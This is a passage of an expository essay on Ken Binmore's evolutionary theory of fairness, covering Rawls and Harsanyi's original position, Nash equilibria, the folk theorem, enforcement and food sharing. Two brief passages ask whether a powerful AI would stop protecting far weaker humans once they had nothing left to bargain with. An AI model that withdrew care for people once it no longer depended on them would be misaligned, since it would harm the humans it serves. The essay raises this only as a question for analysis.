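# Binmore's evolutionary theory of fairness: the original position, empathetic preferences and enforcement

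## The original position from Rawls and Harsanyi to Binmore

The English economist and game theorist Ken Binmore has a theory about where people's sense of fairness comes from and what it is for. He builds it around the original position, an imagined standpoint from which people agree on the rules of their society without knowing which person in it they will be. Philosophers and economists had used it to argue about what justice requires. Binmore thinks the original position describes, in stylised form, a habit that humans evolved and still use every day, mostly without noticing.

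### One thought experiment, two conclusions

The American philosopher John Rawls named the original position in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined free and equal people who must agree on the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own identities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Original Position*, the parties know nothing of their own characters, social circumstances or idea of a good life, but they keep a general knowledge of psychology, economics and biology. Abandoning the weakest looks like a poor principle to someone who may turn out to be the weakest. Rawls concluded that the parties would secure equal basic liberties for everyone, then fair equality of opportunity, and would accept economic inequalities only where these leave the worst-off better off than any other arrangement would.

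The economist John Harsanyi had already used much the same device in 1953, but he concluded in favor of utilitarianism, which ranks societies by the total or average well-being of their members. To understand why he and Rawls reached such different conclusions, readers need to know what economists mean by utility.

The classical utilitarians Bentham and Mill used "utility" to mean happiness. In the modern sense, utilities are numbers that represent a person's choices. If those choices are consistent, one can assign a number to each outcome so that the person behaves as though always choosing the outcome with the largest number. This requires no assumption about the person's motives, so a

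 saint and a miser can both have utility functions.

When utility numbers record only the order of each person's preferences, the option with the highest total can depend on which numbers are chosen. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark illustrate this in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008) with two people, Antoinette and Bernard. Antoinette prefers x to y, and her numbers are 2 for x and 0 for y. Bernard prefers y, and his numbers are 1 for x and 2 for y. The totals favour x by 3 to 2. But Bernard's 2 could be replaced with a 5 without changing the order of his preferences, and y would then win by 5 to 3.

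John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern closed part of this gap in the 1940s by studying choices between lotteries. Someone whose choices among risky prospects meet their consistency conditions acts as though maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes. Only the zero and the unit of this utility scale are arbitrary, as with a thermometer, so we can say that one gain is larger than another for the same person. We still don't know how Antoinette's units compare with Bernard's.

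Harsanyi's move was to turn that comparison into a single person's choice. An impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of a society, complete with that member's tastes and circumstances. When the observer pictures being Bernard for certain, the observer ranks things as Bernard does. The observer's own choices among these odd lotteries also meet the von Neumann and Morgenstern conditions. It follows that the observer has a utility number for every pairing of a person with an outcome, and ranks societies by the plain average of those numbers. That is average utilitarianism, and Harsanyi got there with nothing more exotic than the standard theory of choice under risk. (The economist Amartya Sen objected that numbers which come from attitudes to risk need not measure how well anyone's life is going. Binmore is content with Harsanyi's numbers.)

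Rawls rejected averaging, and De Coninck and Van De Putte (2024) show the difference this makes in *Original position arguments*, with a small example they use to compare rules of choice. There are two people, three policies and two possible states of the world, and nobody has any idea which state is more likely. Someone behind the veil could be either person in either state, so each policy has four possible outcomes for them.

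| Policy | Welfare in the four possible fates | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 1, 3 | 1.75 | 1 |
| C | 6, 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 0 |

Harsanyi's chooser treats the four fates as equally likely and picks C. Rawls's chooser follows the maximin rule, which compares policies only by their worst outcomes, and so rules out C. A and B tie under this rule, but the chooser picks B under a refined version that breaks ties by comparing the next-worst fates, and so on upward. Rawls argued that the parties have no basis for assigning probabilities, and that averaging would have them gamble with the most basic institutions of their society. He also measured people's positions by their share of "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than by utility. Harsanyi thought that absolute priority for the worst-off would lead to extreme policies.

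In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) sides with Harsanyi on method, because he thinks Rawls escaped utilitarianism only by giving up orthodox decision theory. But he also thinks Rawls had the sounder instinct about where people would end up if they used the original position under realistic conditions. In Binmore's view, Rawls should instead have questioned an assumption he shared with Harsanyi.

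### Who keeps the agreement?

When the veil of ignorance lifts, Eve may find that she is rich and that the principles she agreed to will cost her a lot. She then needs a reason to comply. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, points out that Harsanyi and Rawls each had to invent one. Harsanyi called his "moral commitment", and Rawls called his "natural duty", a duty to comply with just institutions. Binmore regards both as wishful thinking. His view has support from David Hume, who held that a promise creates no obligation until human conventions have given promising a meaning. In the original position nobody has even made a promise, because the agreement is imaginary.

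Rawlsians answer the charge that hypothetical contracts cannot bind by saying that the imagined agreement helps people find out what their own convictions about justice already commit them to, and creates no new duties. This seems a fair answer to that charge, but it does not address Binmore's worry about conduct. A person can know what justice requires and still not do it, and a theory of how people in fact manage to live together has to explain what happens then.

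Game theorists have a standard picture of the trouble. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Adam and Eve each choose between a cooperative strategy, dove, and an aggressive one, hawk, without knowing what the other will do. With the payoffs that Binmore uses, and with Adam's utility written first, the game looks like this:

| | Eve plays dove | Eve plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam plays dove** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
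| **Adam plays hawk** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Adam and Eve talk before playing, whether or not they are behind a veil of ignorance, they will probably agree to play dove and get 2 each. But when they play, Adam does better with hawk whatever Eve does. Hawk gives him 3 instead of 2 if she keeps her word, and 1 instead of 0 if she breaks it. The same is true for Eve, so both play hawk and get 1 each.

Adam's payoffs already reflect everything he cares about, so the common objection that he need not be so selfish doesn't affect the argument. If he preferred cooperating with a cooperating Eve to cheating her, his payoff would be larger in the top left cell than in the bottom left one, and they would be playing a different game. Binmore readily admits that this makes the argument a tautology, but he doesn't consider that a flaw, since nobody objects to tautologies in arithmetic.

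Whether real situations have this shape is a matter of fact. Binmore doubts that people have an inner mechanism that commits them to their word and lets others see that it does. He cites laboratory evidence that nearly all subjects who play the game for money end up playing hawk after ten rounds or so. This is evidence about which behaviour lasts among laboratory subjects, and it is weaker evidence about first impulses or the effects of upbringing. Rasmusen (1995), in *Review of Game Theory and the Social Contract*, thinks the theory should include moral education, which Binmore leaves out, because players can gain from a rule that lowers their own payoff for cheating, and a bad conscience is such a rule.

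### Nash equilibrium and the problem of having too many

The outcome in which both play hawk is a Nash equilibrium: a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others. Binmore gives two reasons for caring about such outcomes. If an authoritative book named the rational way to play a game and its advice were not a Nash equilibrium, at least one reader would do better to ignore the book. The other reason has nothing to do with reasoning. Any process that keeps shifting behaviour towards better replies, whether by natural selection or by people copying their more successful neighbours, can come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium. (Biologists' own definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy asks for slightly more than this, but Binmore says they seldom worry about the small print.)

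On the evolutionary reading, Binmore can describe people as if they had struck a rational bargain even when no one has reasoned about anything, much as a biologist can explain birdsong as a way to settle territorial claims without supposing that the birds know this.

Binmore thinks the many scholars who took the Prisoner's Dilemma for the essence of human cooperation were plain wrong. The game has only one equilibrium, and a bad one, and he argues that a species whose whole social life had that form would never have become social. He is interested in games with several equilibria. In the Driving Game, two drivers each get 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 if they do not. Both driving on the left is one equilibrium, and both driving on the right is another. The British and the Japanese have settled on the left and the French and the Americans on the right, and both conventions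 work equally well.

In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to meet but disagree about where. Adam and Eve have lost each other in New York on their honeymoon, and each must decide where to go in the evening without having agreed on a plan at breakfast. If both go to the boxing match, Adam gets 2 and Eve gets 1; if both go to the ballet, Adam gets 1 and Eve gets 2; if they miss each other, both get 0. Both meetings are equilibria. Telling the couple to be rational doesn't help them choose, because going to the boxing match is the best reply to a partner who goes there, and the same is true of the ballet. Nor does telling them to avoid waste, because neither meeting can be improved for one of them without making the other worse off.

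Binmore believes that fairness evolved to solve the problem of equilibrium selection, which is how to settle on one equilibrium when a game has many.

### The game of life and the game of morals

Binmore calls all of people's repeated dealings with one another the game of life. Its rules are physical and biological facts, which nobody can break. Laws and customs are part of how people play the game rather than rules of it, because people can and do break them. Binmore uses "social contract" to mean the set of shared understandings by which a society's members coordinate on one equilibrium of this game. Because the same people meet again and again, the game has a vast number of equilibria, many of them cooperative (a result known as the folk theorem), so a society needs some way to select one. A chief could do this, but foraging bands had no chiefs, according to the anthropological evidence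 that Binmore relies on.

Binmore's answer is a further, imaginary game called the game of morals. It is the same as the game of life, except that any player may at any point appeal to the original position, and so call for everyone to go back behind the veil and bargain again over which equilibrium to play. In Rasmusen's summary, a fair arrangement is one from which nobody would appeal. The rules of the game of morals are not binding. Ślepowroński (2025) explains in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* that players respect the rules because it suits them, and that they can keep to what they have chosen because it is already an equilibrium of the game of life. People don't actually carry out the bargaining, but go straight to the kind of deal it would have produced.

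Binmore deliberately uses small examples, such as who goes through a door first, how long Adam may talk before it is Eve's turn, and how much of a popular dish each person takes when there is not enough to go round. People from the same culture settle such things so smoothly that they hardly notice doing it. This ease shows only that they share some way of coordinating. The claim that this way has the structure of the original position needs separate evidence.

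Binmore's original position differs from Rawls's in that his Adam and Eve know each other's tastes and forget only which of the two they are. To compare being Adam in one situation with being Eve in another, they need what Binmore calls empathetic preferences, and their culture supplies the standard of comparison in those preferences. The bargain can therefore be very unequal, as Ślepowroński stresses, in a way that Rawls's could not. Binmore's analysis yields Harsanyi's utilitarian answer if an outside power enforces the bargain, and an egalitarian answer closer to Rawls's if there is no such power.

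### Hume's side of the argument

Binmore developed his theory in the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract*. *Playing Fair* (1994) introduces the tools and criticizes rival theories, and *Just Playing* (1998) sets out his own. *Natural Justice* (2005) presents the theory to a wider readership.

Binmore's philosophical hero is Hume, who explained people's agreement in moral judgements by their ability to take up the viewpoint of an impartial, "judicious" spectator. Later philosophers, Kant and Rawls among them, used impartial viewpoints to justify moral principles. Binmore returns to Hume's aim of explaining morality. He also follows John Mackie, who argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that morality has no standing apart from the biological and social history of the human species, and who referred readers to anthropology and game theory to learn how it works.

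So the theory is descriptive. Binmore says that neither he nor anyone else has a source of moral authority. He regards his hopes for a better society as accidents of his upbringing and sees no need for such authority to act on them. Ślepowroński correctly objects that the theory is not purely descriptive, since Binmore also writes about constructing a rational ethics and wants fairness norms to guide public policy. Binmore would like people to use the original position, as an available tool, on larger problems. But this is advice to people who already want reform, and it does not oblige anyone else to join them.

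On this account, fairness is a way of balancing power among creatures who can help and harm one another. Does the account give a powerful AI any reason to protect far weaker humans, or does it suggest that such protection would end once the humans had nothing left to bargain with?

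## Why only equilibrium behaviour can enforce fairness

Agreements need enforcing. The state can do this through its courts, but explaining people's good behaviour this way takes the judges' good behaviour for granted. If Adam and Eve signed a contract to play dove in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a court could fine whichever of them played hawk, and with a large enough fine they would both keep their word. Binmore accepts that contracts work like this in a country with decent courts.

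### Laws as conventions

Binmore argues that police officers, judges and rulers are players in the game of life like everyone else, with their own interests. He regards laws as carefully written conventions, since they are not among the rules of that game. Officials will keep enforcing them only while it is in their interest to do so, given what others are doing. Binmore worries less about bribery than about bureaucracies gradually coming to serve bureaucrats instead of the public.

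A whole society has no external enforcement, because everyone who could enforce its rules is a member of it. An arrangement can therefore last only if everyone in it, enforcers included, does best by playing their part as long as the others play theirs. Such an arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, and Binmore calls it self-policing. The argument assumes that people have their own goals and that these sometimes conflict, which seems a safe assumption. It concerns only which arrangements can last, and a zealous new government may well run honest courts for some years out of enthusiasm.

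Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, state the same idea more formally. They assume that people care only about physical outcomes. Passing a law then doesn't change what anyone can do, what happens as a result or how much anyone likes it, so the game of life has the same Nash equilibria after the vote as before. Suppose everyone pays 12.27% of their income in tax because the law requires it. Tax inspectors would take defaulters to court, judges would convict them and jailers would lock them up. Everyone could behave in the same way, for the same reasons, if the legislature had never voted.

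During the Second World War, the United States imprisoned Japanese Americans and took their property. This plainly violated the constitutional guarantee of due process, but the courts allowed it. In Connecticut, shops ignored a law against contraceptives for years, and the police chose not to enforce it.

Legislators can still change behaviour, because once they have voted, people expect one another to act on the vote. Mailath and colleagues compare legislators to someone who suggests a restaurant to a group of friends. The friends go there because they want to eat together and each expects the rest to turn up. A frail old Mafia boss has the same kind of authority. His gunman carries out a killing because he expects the other gangsters to kill him if he refuses, and they have similar expectations about each other.

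The assumption about physical outcomes leaves something out, as Mailath and colleagues acknowledge. If people feel guilty about breaking a law simply because it is the law, passing it changes their payoffs. A theorist can include this guilt in the game's payoffs, but then has to explain how so many people came to feel it.

Binmore doesn't always count the same things as external enforcement. *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* lists mockery and ostracism by one's peers among the external agencies that can enforce an agreement, while *The Origins of Fair Play* describes them as the ordinary means by which players police themselves. Both descriptions make sense, depending on how much of life the game includes. If the game is a single deal between Adam and Eve, their neighbours' contempt comes from outside it, but in the game of life the neighbours are players too. The classification matters because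 Binmore's theory predicts different bargains with and without an outside enforcer.

### The folk theorem

People can avoid the bad outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma without outside enforcement of their agreements, because they meet again. Several game theorists worked this out independently in the early 1950s, so the result is called the folk theorem.

It relies on the idea of a minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold someone who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the worst Eve can do to Adam is to play hawk. He then does best to play hawk too, and gets 1, so 1 is his minimax payoff. In the Battle of the Sexes Eve can go to the ballet every time, and Adam gets 1 by following her there. (She could push him down to 2/3 by going to the boxing match at random one time in three, but Binmore leaves such mixed strategies aside.)

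According to the folk theorem, any outcome that gives every player more than their minimax payoff can be an equilibrium of the indefinitely repeated game, as long as the players are patient enough and can see what the others do. In the proof, each player does what the chosen outcome requires in each round until somebody deviates, and from then on the others hold the deviator to the minimax payoff. A deviator may gain for one round but loses in every round after that. If the players care enough about the future, nobody gains by deviating, so the plan is an equilibrium. For example, Adam and Eve could go to the boxing match on odd days and the ballet on even days, for an average payoff of 1½ each.

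The others may not carry out the punishment, since it can hurt them as well. Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*, surveys the answers to this problem. James Friedman showed in 1971 that players can threaten to go back to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. The threat is credible because each player in that equilibrium is already making a best reply. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved that the harsher minimax threats can be credible too, if the players reward those who do the punishing.

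### How patient, and how well informed?

The standard measure of patience is the discount factor, δ. A payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ now. A δ of 0.9 can mean that Adam is slightly impatient, or that he thinks there is a one in ten chance that this meeting will be the last. A payoff of 1 in every round from now on is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

Suppose that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Adam and Eve both begin with dove, and both switch to hawk for good as soon as either has played hawk. If Adam follows this strategy, he gets 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − δ). If he cheats, he gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Both are worth 4 when δ is 1/2. When δ is higher, he does better by cooperating. At 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and cheating 7. If δ is the chance of meeting again, a value of 1/2 means that Adam and Eve can expect only two meetings in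 all.

Dealers in the Antwerp diamond market pass stones to each other without contracts and permanently exclude anyone they suspect of cheating. Binmore observes that people who live together usually punish more mildly, since they or a cousin may be the next offender. Foragers first laugh at the culprit, then stop talking to him, and expel him only if he persists. At home, most punishment is a slightly gruffer greeting that neither side consciously notices.

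Milder punishments deter cheating only if the players are more patient. If Adam and Eve punish a cheat with two rounds of hawk and then forgive, cheating gains 1 now and loses 1 in each of the next two rounds. Deterrence therefore requires δ + δ² to be at least 1, so δ must be at least about 0.62. A single round of punishment in this game would not deter anyone who discounts the future at all.

All this assumes that Eve finds out. In *Morality and Advantage*, Gauthier (1967) imagines two hostile nations that have agreed to disarm. Each gains from the other's disarmament and loses a little from its own. If each can see what the other does, both have good reason to keep the pact, because a violation would restart the arms race. If they cannot, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. He concludes that merely prudent nations "will adhere openly and violate secretly".

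In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Eve discovers any given act of cheating with probability q and punishes it permanently when she does, Adam needs a δ of at least 1/(1 + q). This threshold is 1/2 again when discovery is certain and 0.8 when q is 1/4. If there is no chance of discovery, no amount of patience is enough. Binmore thinks the members of small foraging bands could watch one another with little effort. He also warns that in a corrupt society, where nearly everyone is guilty, any one person's chance of punishment is tiny, so harsh penalties for the unlucky few deter hardly anybody, as Americans found under Prohibition.

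Larger groups are even harder for the theory to explain. Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, objects that the folk theorem's equilibria lack dynamic stability in games with several players, so a population pushed slightly away from one need not return. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, replies that no single strategy in a repeated game would meet this standard, yet evolution must produce some outcome in such games. He expects populations to drift for long periods among equilibria with the same payoffs. He may well be right, but it is not obvious what would stop a population from drifting to a point where too few people still punish.

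### A strong party and a weak one

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Adam and Eve can hurt each other equally. The folk theorem has harsher consequences when one player can hurt the other more. In a helping game, for example, a strong party gives up c each round to protect a weak one and receives a service worth b in return. If the strong party fails to protect, the weak one withdraws the service for good, which is the harshest punishment it can inflict.

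The strong party gets b − c each round if it keeps the deal, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ). If it abandons the deal, it gets b in the current round, since the weak party has not yet noticed, and nothing afterwards. Keeping the deal is at least as good when δ is at least c/b. In the table, c is 1, and the last two columns show what each choice is worth to a patient strong party with a δ of 0.9.

| Worth of the service (b) | Lowest δ that sustains protection | Value of protecting | Value of stopping |
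|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 40 | 5 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | none | −2 | 0.8 |

A very useful weak party is safe even with a rather impatient protector. When the service is worth only slightly more than the protection costs, the arrangement needs a protector who looks well ahead. When it is worth less, patience doesn't help at all. The strong party's minimax payoff is 0, protection would leave it with −0.2 a round, and the folk theorem covers only outcomes that beat the minimax. (The weak party has to be willing to serve as well, but if protection is worth a lot to it this is the easier condition to meet.)

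Suppose the strong party can take the service by force, at a cost of f per round for guards and badly done work. If f is less than b, the strong party's fallback rises from 0 to b − f. By dropping the deal, it saves c now but loses f − c in every later round, so protection lasts only if δ is at least c/f. This condition does not depend on the value of the service. A service worth 5 that costs 1.25 to seize gives the weak party no more security than a service worth 1.25 that it can freely withhold. If seizing the service costs only 0.8, the weak party has no protection at any δ, however valuable the service is.

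Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, makes a similar point about history. Slaves cannot walk away from the social contract, and he suggests that this may be why so many societies between the foragers and modern times were so unequal. Gauthier's disarmament story also illustrates the point. One of two nations secretly develops a missile defence that makes it invulnerable. It used to prefer the pact to an arms race, but now it prefers the arms race, which it expects to win. The other nation can still rearm, but that threat no longer deters the invulnerable one.

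The weak party could still get protection in other ways. If its service is worth 0.8 but it also can and would do damage of 0.45 a round, the threshold returns to 0.8. Affection lowers c, because payoffs include everything a player cares about. If a protector is fond enough of the weak party that c falls below zero, it will protect it without any threat. The arithmetic is the same whether the strong party is a state, a slaveholder or an AI system, but the sizes of b, c and f depend on the case.

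### When the players know there is a last round

The folk theorem also requires that the players not know when the game will end. If Adam and Eve know that round 100 is the last, they will both play hawk in it because they have nothing left to lose. But then good behaviour in round 99 earns no reward, so they play hawk in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A weak party has the same problem if its protector knows when the service will stop being useful, and the deal can break down long before that date.

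Skyrms presses this point against Binmore, because people, societies and presumably humanity all have finite lives. He doesn't think the objection is fatal, and he finds the beginnings of an answer in a 1950 experiment. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two people play a lopsided version of the Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times. Both players cooperated in 60 of the rounds, and both played their equilibrium strategies in only 14. Flood took this as evidence against the idea of equilibrium. John Nash, whose idea it was, answered that the hundred rounds made up one long game, in which conditional cooperation is very nearly an equilibrium. He added that nobody could reason backwards through so many rounds.

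Later theorists developed three repairs from Nash's remarks and some of Harsanyi's ideas. Skyrms asks what people would be choosing under each repair in the game of morals, where they appeal to the original position to select an equilibrium.

Bounded reasoning poses the least difficulty. If players are simple enough, they can return good for good and bad for bad but cannot count a hundred rounds in order to cheat in the last one. Abraham Neyman showed this in 1985 for players modelled as small automata, and there is now a folk theorem for such players too. People in the game of morals still choose a Nash equilibrium, but with fewer strategies available. Skyrms thinks this fits Binmore's programme fairly well.

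Another way to sustain cooperation is to let people settle for a plan that is nearly the best. Against a partner who punishes permanently, the best plan for a hundred rounds of Binmore's Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate 99 times and then cheat, which brings 201 in total. Cooperating throughout brings 200, and many people wouldn't bother to cheat for an extra hundredth of a point per round. But people differ in how much they will pass up, and nobody can sensibly legislate how much they should. A social contract that relies on people passing up large gains will tend to be unstable.

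The remaining repair relies on uncertainty about what the other players are like. If Adam thinks Eve may be someone who always returns cooperation, he has a reason to cooperate until near the end of the game, and a selfish Eve has a reason to keep him thinking so. The folk theorem holds here too, given suitable beliefs. But people in the game of morals would then be choosing what everyone believes about everyone else. Skyrms compares this to picking an ideology or planning a propaganda campaign, and considers it very far from what Binmore had in mind.

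Yet Binmore has used this repair himself, in a model of a job market where eight employers and nine workers are matched anonymously in each period. Each person has a one in eight chance of being a natural reciprocator, who pays well or works hard until they see anyone do otherwise. Everyone else is self-interested, but in one equilibrium wages and effort stay high until the final period. The players' beliefs about each other are true, so the equilibrium doesn't depend on propaganda. Skyrms allows for something similar when he suggests basing the beliefs on how people actually reason, and this seems the best way to defend Binmore's theory when lives are finite. However, the theory then depends on some people really being reciprocators.

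### How fairness balances power

Binmore thinks fairness operates within limits set by power, whereas many people think of it as an alternative to power that restrains the strong. He points out that the traditional figure of Justice carries a sword as well as scales. In a passage of *Natural Justice* that Ślepowroński quotes, he places power in the rules of the game of life, which determine who can do what and when. These rules fix the minimax payoffs and therefore which social contracts are possible. People then use fairness to choose one of these contracts.

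The helping game shows how wide a range of norms this can leave. Suppose protection is worth 5 to the weak party and costs the strong one 1, and δ is 0.9 for both. The service the weak party gives in return can vary in size, and it costs the weak party as much as it benefits the strong one. The strong party will keep its side of the bargain if the service is worth at least 1.11, and the weak party will keep its side if the service is worth no more than 4.5. Every level in between is self-policing. A norm that set the service at 2 would leave the weak party much better off than one that set it at 4, and both could last for generations. No norm could sustain a level of 0.5, even if people preached it. If the strong party could seize part of the service, both ends of the range would move in its favour.

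"Balancing power" overstates the role of fairness unless power leaves a wide range of arrangements to choose from. Binmore therefore advises reformers to work out first which arrangements could sustain themselves, given the levers of power available, and only then ask which of those is best.

### Gauthier's complaint

Binmore quotes an objection to this way of thinking from Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986): "Were duty no more than interest, morals would be superfluous." If everyone keeps to fair arrangements out of self-interest, calling them fair seems to add nothing.

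Binmore replies that self-interested people do not necessarily fall into anarchy, since sensible people take account of what others are doing. His stronger point is that self-interest leaves too much undecided. Adam has a selfish reason to drive on the left in Britain, but selfishness could not have determined which side the British chose in the first place.

People can fail to reach an equilibrium even when it looks like the obvious choice. In the Stag Hunt, Adam and Eve get 4 each if both play dove and 2 each if both play hawk, while a lone dove gets 0 and a lone hawk gets 3. Both outcomes in which they match are equilibria, and the first is better for both of them. Suppose they are both playing hawk and Adam promises to play dove from now on. Eve can't infer from this that he will, because he gains if she plays dove whatever he plans to do himself. People in this position need a shared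 way to switch together, even if duty and interest never conflict.

Gauthier's own earlier article lends this some support. At the end, he concedes that a system which benefits everybody may contain no principle for dividing the benefits, and that people who merely keep advantageous bargains have no concern with fairness. In Binmore's theory, the role of fairness is to divide those benefits.

But Binmore's reply does not answer another argument in the article. Gauthier describes a morality that is good for everyone if everyone follows it, but that requires acts that leave the person who performs them worse off even in the long run. The nations in his story would both gain if they both kept the pact even when they could break it secretly. On Binmore's account, such a morality cannot last among purely prudent people. Gauthier agrees, and admits that nobody can give a self-interested reason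 for being moral in this sense. But he adds that people could be trustworthy, keeping a commitment because they made it.

Binmore allows that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, a habit he traces to a time when everyone in the band was related in some way. He doubts that people can reliably recognise who is trustworthy, because the newspapers are full of successful deceit. If he is right, people can't achieve some cooperation that would benefit everyone. This loss could be an argument against relying on the theory to design institutions, if people turned out to be more trustworthy than he thinks, but it isn't an argument against the theory as a description.

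Seabright sharpens the charge of superfluity. If early humans watched each other closely enough to enforce cooperation, they could also have bargained openly over which equilibrium to play, and anyone with a sense of justice would have lost out to harder bargainers. If they didn't, their arrangements had to survive determined cheats whom nobody saw. He thinks the second case is the true one. Hunters split up in the forest, and someone who found honey could eat some and hide the rest.

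Binmore concedes that open bargaining can replace fairness, and often does in modern commerce. But he holds that fairness came before language, when nobody could have negotiated, and that people now use it mostly where negotiating is impossible or more trouble than it is worth. The point about trouble is convincing, as nobody wants to haggle over who goes through a doorway first. He is less convincing about the hidden honey. He notes that neighbours enjoy keeping an eye on each other, and that someone who fails to shun an outsider risks becoming one, but neither helps when there was no witness. His claim about language also means that fairness must have arisen among creatures who could share food and punish those who didn't, but could not yet discuss terms.

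## How bargaining behind a veil could have evolved from food sharing

Binmore begins his history of fairness with vampire bats, which share food without negotiating. *Reciprocal Altruism Between Male Vampire Bats, Desmodus Rotundus* (Denault and McFarlane, 1995) cites earlier work showing that a bat can starve after 48 to 72 hours without blood, and that about 8% of adults fail to feed on an average night. A hungry bat begs from a roostmate, which sometimes regurgitates part of its own meal. *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* (Wilkinson, 1984) found that sharing among wild bats depended equally and independently on kinship and on how much opportunity two bats had to return the favour. Unrelated bats in captivity also fed each other in turn.

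Kinship may matter even less than that. Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, found that 64% of the pairs that shared food were unrelated, compared with the 67% expected if the bats ignored kinship. Past help from a roostmate predicted donations better than relatedness did.

Binmore goes further and says that a bat that refuses to help risks going without help later. This is plausible, but there is less evidence for it. In their review *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?*, Carter and Wilkinson say that nobody can be sure the bats reciprocate until researchers test how the bats treat a partner that gives nothing back. Biologists have also become more cautious about claiming reciprocity in animals generally, and the review *Game theory in biology* reports that firm evidence of it outside humans is rare.

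### A pact made before the hunt

Binmore asks what two foragers would agree to if they could write an insurance contract. Suppose Adam and Eve forage separately. Each day one comes home with four portions of food and the other with nothing, and each is equally likely to be the lucky one. The first portion matters most to a hungry person, so let one portion be worth 6 units of utility, two worth 9, three worth 11 and four worth 12.

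| Portions the lucky one gives away | Utility of the lucky one | Utility of the unlucky one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 11 | 6 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 8.5 |

When Adam and Eve make the pact, neither knows who will be lucky. Binmore calls this a veil of uncertainty. They face the same odds, so they both want the pact that is best for them on average, and they agree to share equally. Each only has to care about what happens to them on a bad day, so neither has to be generous or imagine being anyone else.

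Once the food is home, the lucky one would rather keep it. But Adam and Eve will meet again, so by the folk theorem they can sustain a sharing pact without a court to enforce it. Giving away two portions lowers the lucky one's payoff by 3 today, while the pact is worth 3 a day more than having no pact. If a breach ends the pact for good, sharing is worthwhile when the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. If the pact requires giving only one portion, the loss today is 1 and the later gain is 2.5 a day, so a δ of about 0.29 is enough.

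Binmore thinks the resemblance between this pact and a bargain in the original position is no accident. He argues that if evolution equipped people to solve insurance problems, it also gave them much of what they need to use the original position.

### Relatives, and strangers taken for relatives

Sharing is easier to establish in families. According to a rule the biologist William Hamilton published in 1963, evolution should lead animals to weight a relative's fitness by their degree of relationship, which is the chance that a new gene in one is also in the other. This chance is 1/2 for siblings and 1/8 for full cousins.

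If the utilities in the table also measure fitness, a lucky Adam will give his hungry sister one portion even if they never meet again. He loses 1 and she gains 6, which he counts as 3. He keeps the next portion because he would lose 2 by giving it away and would count her extra 3 as only 1.5. He would give his cousin nothing if they were never to meet again, because he counts only an eighth of her gains as his own, so her 6 adds just 0.75. But a pact to share equally is easier to keep with a cousin than with a stranger, because counting an eighth of her gains lowers the δ he needs from 0.5 to about 0.36.

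People behind a veil need a rate at which to trade one person's units of utility against another's, and in Binmore's theory relatives can also use these fractions for that. He guesses that humans are born with a capacity to estimate how closely they are related to those around them. But the fraction isn't enough on its own. Adam and Eve can each use it to decide how much to give up for the other, but someone who might turn out to be either of them needs a standard that favours neither.

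Binmore borrows the next step from the philosopher Peter Singer's image of an expanding circle of moral concern. Members of a band treated people who married or were adopted into it as honorary relatives because, Binmore says, people who deal only with relatives have no other model for how to behave. Treating a stranger as a sister is a mistake, and a habit that works in the family usually does badly outside it and dies out. But the habit can last if it happens to be an equilibrium of the new game with outsiders.

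In the food-sharing example, Adam might mistakenly give one portion to an unrelated woman whenever he is lucky. If she never gives him anything, he is worse off. If she makes the same mistake, they both average 8.5 instead of 6. Neither then gains by stopping if δ is at least 0.29, as long as the other would stop in response.

Brotherly feeling leads people to give whether or not they get anything back, so a stranger could take the food and return nothing. The habit of giving therefore needs to come with a readiness to drop partners who don't reciprocate. People may well have learned this readiness at home, since relatives also deal with each other repeatedly, but that is an extra assumption.

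Binmore calls this part of his history a guess. He wants a path of small steps because he doesn't believe a single lucky mutation could have produced something as complicated as a sense of fairness. In *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?* (2001), he suggests that the basic procedure is in people's genes and that culture adapted it for use with strangers.

### Pretending to be someone else

So far Adam has been uncertain only about his own luck. He may really go hungry tomorrow. In the original position, Eve takes the place of "Adam on a bad day" in his calculation, and he has to pretend that he might turn out to be her, which he knows is impossible.

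Binmore tries to show that the step from food sharing to bargaining behind a veil is small. When people plan ahead, they weight the payoff of each possible future self by how likely it is. When they deal with family, they weight each relative's payoff by how closely they are related. Both calculations are weighted averages, so evolution only had to combine them and put another person in the place of a future self. He adds that people want different things when they are tired and hungry than when they are comfortable, so their future selves are already a little like other people.

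This may explain how someone could do the calculation, but not why they would act on the answer. Suppose that Adam is much the better forager and is the lucky one nine days out of ten. With no pact, he averages 10.8 and Eve 1.2. Adam knows how good he is, so he turns down equal sharing, which would give them 9 each. He would accept a pact in which he gives Eve one portion when he is lucky and she gives him three when she is. He would then average 11 and she would average 6.

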